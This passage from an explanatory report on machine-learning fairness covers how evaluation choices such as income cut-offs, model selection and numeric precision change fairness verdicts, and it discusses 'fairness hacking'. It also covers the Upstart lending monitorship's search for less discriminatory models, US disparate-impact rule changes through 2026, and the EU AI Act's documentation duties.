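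Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with exact incomes and moved the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, training new models each time. Both accuracy and the fairness gaps changed substantially. Achieving demographic parity or equal true positive rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, the usual cut-off. A fairness method tested only at the usual cut-off would therefore appear to sacrifice less accuracy than it often does. At high cut-offs, so few people counted as high earners that the researchers could hardly compare the methods' true positive rates.

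*FETA* (2022) sets the cut-off at $30,000 to make the test harder, because Ding and colleagues had found the worst unfairness around that point. This gives a fairness method more to correct, so it may make the method's improvement look larger. Readers can allow for this because the paper explains its choice of cut-off.

### Choosing the final model

Teams usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best average score on held-out data. For the ordinary models in their image benchmark, Tan and colleagues instead found the best accuracy any version achieved for each of the two groups, then chose the version closest to that pair of scores.

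Suppose three versions have accuracies for groups A and B of (95%, 70%), (90%, 78%) and (85%, 80%). The best scores are 95% for A and 80% for B. The distances from that point are 10, $\sqrt{5^2+2^2}\approx5.4$ and 10, so the rule picks the second version. If group A makes up 90% of people, the first version has the best average accuracy, 92.5% compared with 88.8% for the second.

The rule made much less difference in the benchmark itself. It gave the same results as choosing by average on two of the seven data sets. The table shows the other five, with accuracy or AUC in per cent.

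| Data set | Overall, best average | Overall, nearest | Gap, best average | Gap, nearest | Standard deviation of gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.6 | 86.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | 92.8 | 92.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Facet | 67.9 | 67.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| HAM10000 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Fitz17k | 89.8 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The gap shrank on all five datasets, but each reduction is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Equalized odds and demographic parity got slightly worse on HAM10000 and Facet, so which selection rule is better depends on the metric. The choice of rule mattered far more in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, where some groups were tiny.

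Any selection rule can also pick a model that scored well by luck. Tan and colleagues tested whether specialised fairness methods improved accuracy for both groups compared with ordinary training. One method, DFR, which adjusts a model after training, seemed to do so for all seven data sets on the held-out data they used to choose between versions, but for only two on the final test data.

### Verdicts near the pass mark

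Auditors often turn a fairness score into a pass or a fail, so a tiny change in the score can reverse the verdict. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records and threshold fixed and changed only the computer's arithmetic, such as how it rounded numbers. Their tasks covered income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. These changes flipped some decisions about people close to the threshold, but did not reverse any verdict in the main planned tests. When they weighted the records to represent the population, one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just over the limit of 0.05.

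Running a language model with less precise numbers, as companies often do to save money, had larger effects. One model with 24 billion weights classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the rates for men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, so the model passed a test it had failed. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the less precise version failed too. It had passed because it classified more people as employed, and the researchers found no evidence that it was fairer.

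Whenever a change reversed a pass or fail verdict at the original thresholds, the margin of error had already included the threshold. Reporting the margin in the audit would therefore have shown readers that the verdict was uncertain.

### Honest choices and fairness hacking

According to Simson and colleagues, Meding and Hagendorff used the term "fairness hacking" for calculating many fairness metrics and reporting only the best. Simson and colleagues extend the term to keeping the same metric but changing the groups or the test set until the score looks good. They compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result becomes statistically significant.

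The reported score doesn't show why the developer made a choice or whether they had already seen the results, and both matter in judging whether the choice was honest. Leaving non-citizens out of the test set is reasonable if the programme serves only citizens, but it is fairness hacking if the programme serves everyone and the developer left them out after seeing that they lowered the score. A developer who tries several evaluations and keeps the most sensible-looking one can mislead without intending to, because a flattering result may make an evaluation seem sensible.

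Zhang and Chu therefore propose that auditors declare the groups, weights, tests and computing set-up before scoring anything, then report how much each verdict varies across the declared configurations, separately from sampling error. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the scores from every evaluation. This takes little compute for a finished model, which does not need retraining. Comparing design choices does require training. A random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important effects almost perfectly, but it ranked the minor ones poorly. Simson and colleagues warn developers not to use the analysis to find the combination with the best score, because that would be another form of hacking.

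Even if every score is published, someone still has to choose which evaluations to include. A company could improve its typical score by adding several that merge all minorities into one group. Regulators or the people affected could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluations themselves, but they would need access to the model's predictions and the group labels.

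## Surveys of practice and rules on disclosing design choices

Outsiders rarely get that kind of access, and developers who have it often don't compare how their design choices affect different groups. One reason is that the average score gives them no reason to check. Another is that research and teaching have so far offered little help in working out which choice caused a disparity.

### What researchers study and what students notice

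For *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), Black, Naidu and colleagues collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022. Only about 300 dealt with a concrete cause of unfairness at a particular stage of development. Most of the research focused on the modelling stage, with heavy emphasis on techniques for reducing disparities. A team can use such a technique to narrow a gap without learning which setting produced the gap.

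Earlier stages had received less attention. Black and colleagues found no tools that help developers trace how data preparation affects fairness. Yet they cite medical research in which different ways of filling in missing values gave very similar overall performance but different accuracy gaps between groups. Their main search relied on words such as "fairness" and "disparity", so it could have missed statistical work on penalties that never mentions fairness.

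They also describe a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm, the students formed small teams and chose a field such as lending or child welfare. They had 30 minutes to describe a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

Many of the answers were vague or implausible. The child welfare team blamed harm to Black communities on a race field with only three categories (White, Black and Other), but it is hard to see how that could raise Black families' risk scores. The finance team blamed developers' biases. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data. They may be right, but a developer couldn't tell from that answer what to change.

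The exercise shows that a lecture and some technical training are not enough, but it is weak evidence about professionals. The students had half an hour, and the paper does not mention a model they could experiment with. An engineer with a week and a working system could retrain it under different settings and look at the results. Black and colleagues say that practitioners they have worked with on public policy have similar difficulties, and they cite research that attributes these to time pressure and a lack of company support for ethical work.

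Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that some financial companies have tested their models for discrimination for years, while others may not test at all. Outsiders can see even less of how language models are built, since most of the recent technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed describe the developers' filters vaguely or not at all.

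### Equally accurate models with different disparities

American discrimination law has given some lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. The test for a lending model has three steps. The first is whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, such as Black applicants. If it does, the second is whether the model serves a legitimate business need. If it does, the third is whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need. A lender that refuses to adopt such an alternative may be breaking the law.

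The third step matters for machine learning because many different models can predict about equally well, which is called model multiplicity. The table illustrates this by comparing the model from the first loan example with an invented alternative.

| | First model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, group A | 36 | 43 |
| Wrongful refusals, group B | 15 | 8 |
| Bad loans, group A | 36 | 34 |
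| Bad loans, group B | 5 | 7 |
| Total approvals | 760 | 760 |
| Approval rate, group A | 80% | 79% |
| Approval rate, group B | 40% | 49% |

The alternative model makes the same number of loans and the same number of each kind of mistake. If all loans are the same size and equally profitable, the lender loses nothing by switching. The lender can't defend the first model as necessary for accuracy, because the two are equally accurate.

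Lawyers often measure the disparity by the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the other's. In this example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Even a model that never made a mistake would have a ratio of only 0.63, because the two groups repay at different rates. A low ratio is therefore a reason to search for alternatives, but it doesn't prove that a better model exists.

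A search also covers only the settings that somebody thought to vary, so finding nothing doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. The top candidate may have scored best partly by luck. If 100 candidates had the same true ratio, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.01, the best would typically look about 0.025 better than it really was. Testing that candidate on fresh records would expose this error but wouldn't fill a more basic gap in lending data, which contain no repayment records for people the lender refused.

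### The Upstart review

The fullest public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that Upstart charged people more if they had attended historically Black colleges or colleges that serve many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, working with two technical firms.

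Before any testing began, Upstart changed how its model grouped colleges, from their students' average admission test scores to their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority group were in effect equal, on average, to the rest.

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but Black applicants had an adverse impact ratio below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for alternative models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The investigators used an optimisation method to try many combinations of input features, leaving some out each time, and varied the settings that developers fix before training. They measured each new model's accuracy and the gaps between groups.

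In their search, the investigators varied the choice of features and tuned the training settings, but left the prediction target alone. Black and colleagues criticise the search as blind and expensive because it changed only the features, which is not quite right given the tuning. The investigators also avoided fairness techniques that use race to adjust a model, since these could themselves break the law. Using estimates of race only to compare finished models carries less legal risk.

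Most of the candidate models were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity, and the monitor concentrated on two. Upstart's measure of error combines the risk of default with the risk that a borrower repays early, which costs investors interest. The table compares the two alternatives with the existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error, in Upstart's points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
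| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The public report leaves out the exact ratios to protect commercial information, so readers can't judge how much fairness would have improved in exchange for the lost accuracy.

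The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but all three models predicted too many defaults in one test, and nobody knows how many refused applicants would have repaid. Upstart itself would have earned more under either alternative, because it collects a fee on each loan.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. Recommending a replacement for an outdated model made little sense, so the monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions.

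### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It rejected the proposed standard for judging whether an alternative model is accurate enough, which determines whether a search for alternatives leads to any change.

The monitor split past loans into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The standard error of the average result was 10 points. The monitor proposed counting any alternative model as accurate enough if its average error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Upstart instead compares two models on each part and checks whether one is consistently better.

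An invented example shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose the existing model's errors on the five parts are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model averages 100 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 105 is within the monitor's range. But the alternative's error is exactly 5 higher on every part, so Upstart would reject it.

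Upstart's method is the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate. It does not settle whether the difference is large enough to matter to the business. The monitor's method doesn't settle that very well either, because its range depends on the amount of testing. With 15 test results instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, even though nothing about the lender's business had changed. Model 2 would only just qualify. (Relman Colfax thinks 5 is probably too narrow, because repeated splits of the same data are not independent.)

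A more direct approach is to look at the loss of accuracy a company tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders rebuild a model only when a standard measure of accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, and they apply the same limit to alternative models. Upstart typically updates its model only for a gain of at least one point. On that evidence, it would have little reason to object to an alternative that was half a point worse, but Model 2's loss was almost five times Upstart's threshold.

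The monitor also tested whether such losses last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. This suggests small differences can fade as conditions change. However, the monitor had used data from the later period to choose which features to drop, and it tested a simplified model instead of Upstart's full system.

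Upstart argued that it depends on investors who care strongly about accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that developers have already optimised the existing model for the chosen measure, so nearly every alternative will score at least slightly worse on it. A company that insists on equal accuracy will therefore seldom adopt a fairer model, however carefully it searches. The parties had not resolved this when the review ended in March 2024, and no court has settled it.

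Upstart says it has since adopted adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds the result back into training. It plans to use the technique for disparate impact only when the ratio falls below 0.80, citing the technique's drawbacks. The monitor did not check how well the technique works.

### US disparate-impact rules in December 2026

The federal government has since removed much of the legal pressure behind such reviews. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later, in the most important change for lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amended rule provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, though intentional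 discrimination is still illegal.

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws partly because those laws refer to effects, which the credit law does not. The Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows such claims. The old rule relied on the law's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. Critics such as the National Consumer Law Center (*CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections*) point to 50 years of consistent support for the old reading from Congress, courts and regulators.

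The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in May, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. One plaintiff, BLDS, worked on the Upstart review. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, since lenders with no legal duty to look for alternatives have less reason to pay for a search.

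The effect depends on the type of loan. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), the largest changes will probably be in personal loans, credit cards and car loans. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed removing its regulations on such claims, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them. Some states, including New Jersey, have their own disparate-impact rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (NFHA, 2026).

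Other federal departments have made similar changes. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

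These changes matter for design choices because few developers pick a weight penalty or a set of features in order to harm a group. If a personal-loan lender's setting accidentally halves Black applicants' approval rate, those applicants have no claim under the revised Regulation B, even if an equally accurate alternative exists. They would have to rely on state law or wait for the court to restore the old rule.

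### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most models that assess people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes into use, its developers must have data governance practices that cover "the relevant design choices", the origin of the data and possible biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

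Article 10 concerns data, so it clearly covers a decision to drop small racial groups from a training set, but it less clearly covers the choice of a loss function or a weight penalty. Annex IV of the Act is more useful for those because it requires technical documentation of the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is designed to optimise. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. Neither provision requires a developer to search for a fairer model of similar accuracy.

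The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Article 10 would not normally cover the filters used to train a general-purpose language model, because the Act regulates those models separately.

### Does documentation change decisions?

Researchers have proposed several ways to record design choices voluntarily. The best known is the datasheet, in which the creators of a data set answer questions about how they collected it and what could go wrong. A datasheet could show that the creators used a word list, but it would not normally cover the loss function or the rule for choosing the final model. Black and colleagues propose pipeline cards, which are meant to help developers consider fairness at every stage, from defining the problem to monitoring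 the finished system.

If developers published the text that their filters removed, outsiders could check it. Dodge and colleagues could measure what the word list removed from C4 only because they rebuilt the collection without the list. But a public archive of removed pages would also redistribute pornography, hate speech and personal information. A developer could reduce that risk by instead publishing removal rates by dialect and topic, and letting approved researchers inspect the pages under supervision.

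Disclosing a setting is of little use without reporting its effects. A model card stating that a lender used an L2 penalty of 0.1 would mean nothing to an applicant and little to an auditor. A table of approval and error rates for each group at three penalty strengths would show whether the choice mattered. The table would take more work, since someone has to train the extra models, but lenders already train many versions of a model before choosing one.

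There is little evidence that such forms change what developers do. As of 2023, Black and colleagues knew of some preliminary evaluations of datasheets, but none that tested them while a team was building a real model. The Upstart case is more encouraging about outside scrutiny. The company stopped using admission test scores after public criticism and strengthened its testing during the review. But it also faced legal pressure and questions from senators, so we can't credit these changes to disclosure alone.

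Public data could let outsiders do some of this work without a company's cooperation. In 2024 the parties to the Upstart review called for lenders to report data on personal loans, as they already do for mortgages and were about to do for small-business loans. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued in May 2026 narrowed the small-business scheme by dropping data on prices, reasons for refusal and detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Those categories would have been useful because merging groups can hide a disparity, as the re-evaluation studies showed.

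Researchers could test with fairly little effort whether documentation changes the choices teams make. They could give every team in a company or a course the same data, ask half of them to fill in a pipeline card, and then compare the error rates of the models that the two halves choose. Comparing only the cards would not show whether filling them in had changed any team's choices.
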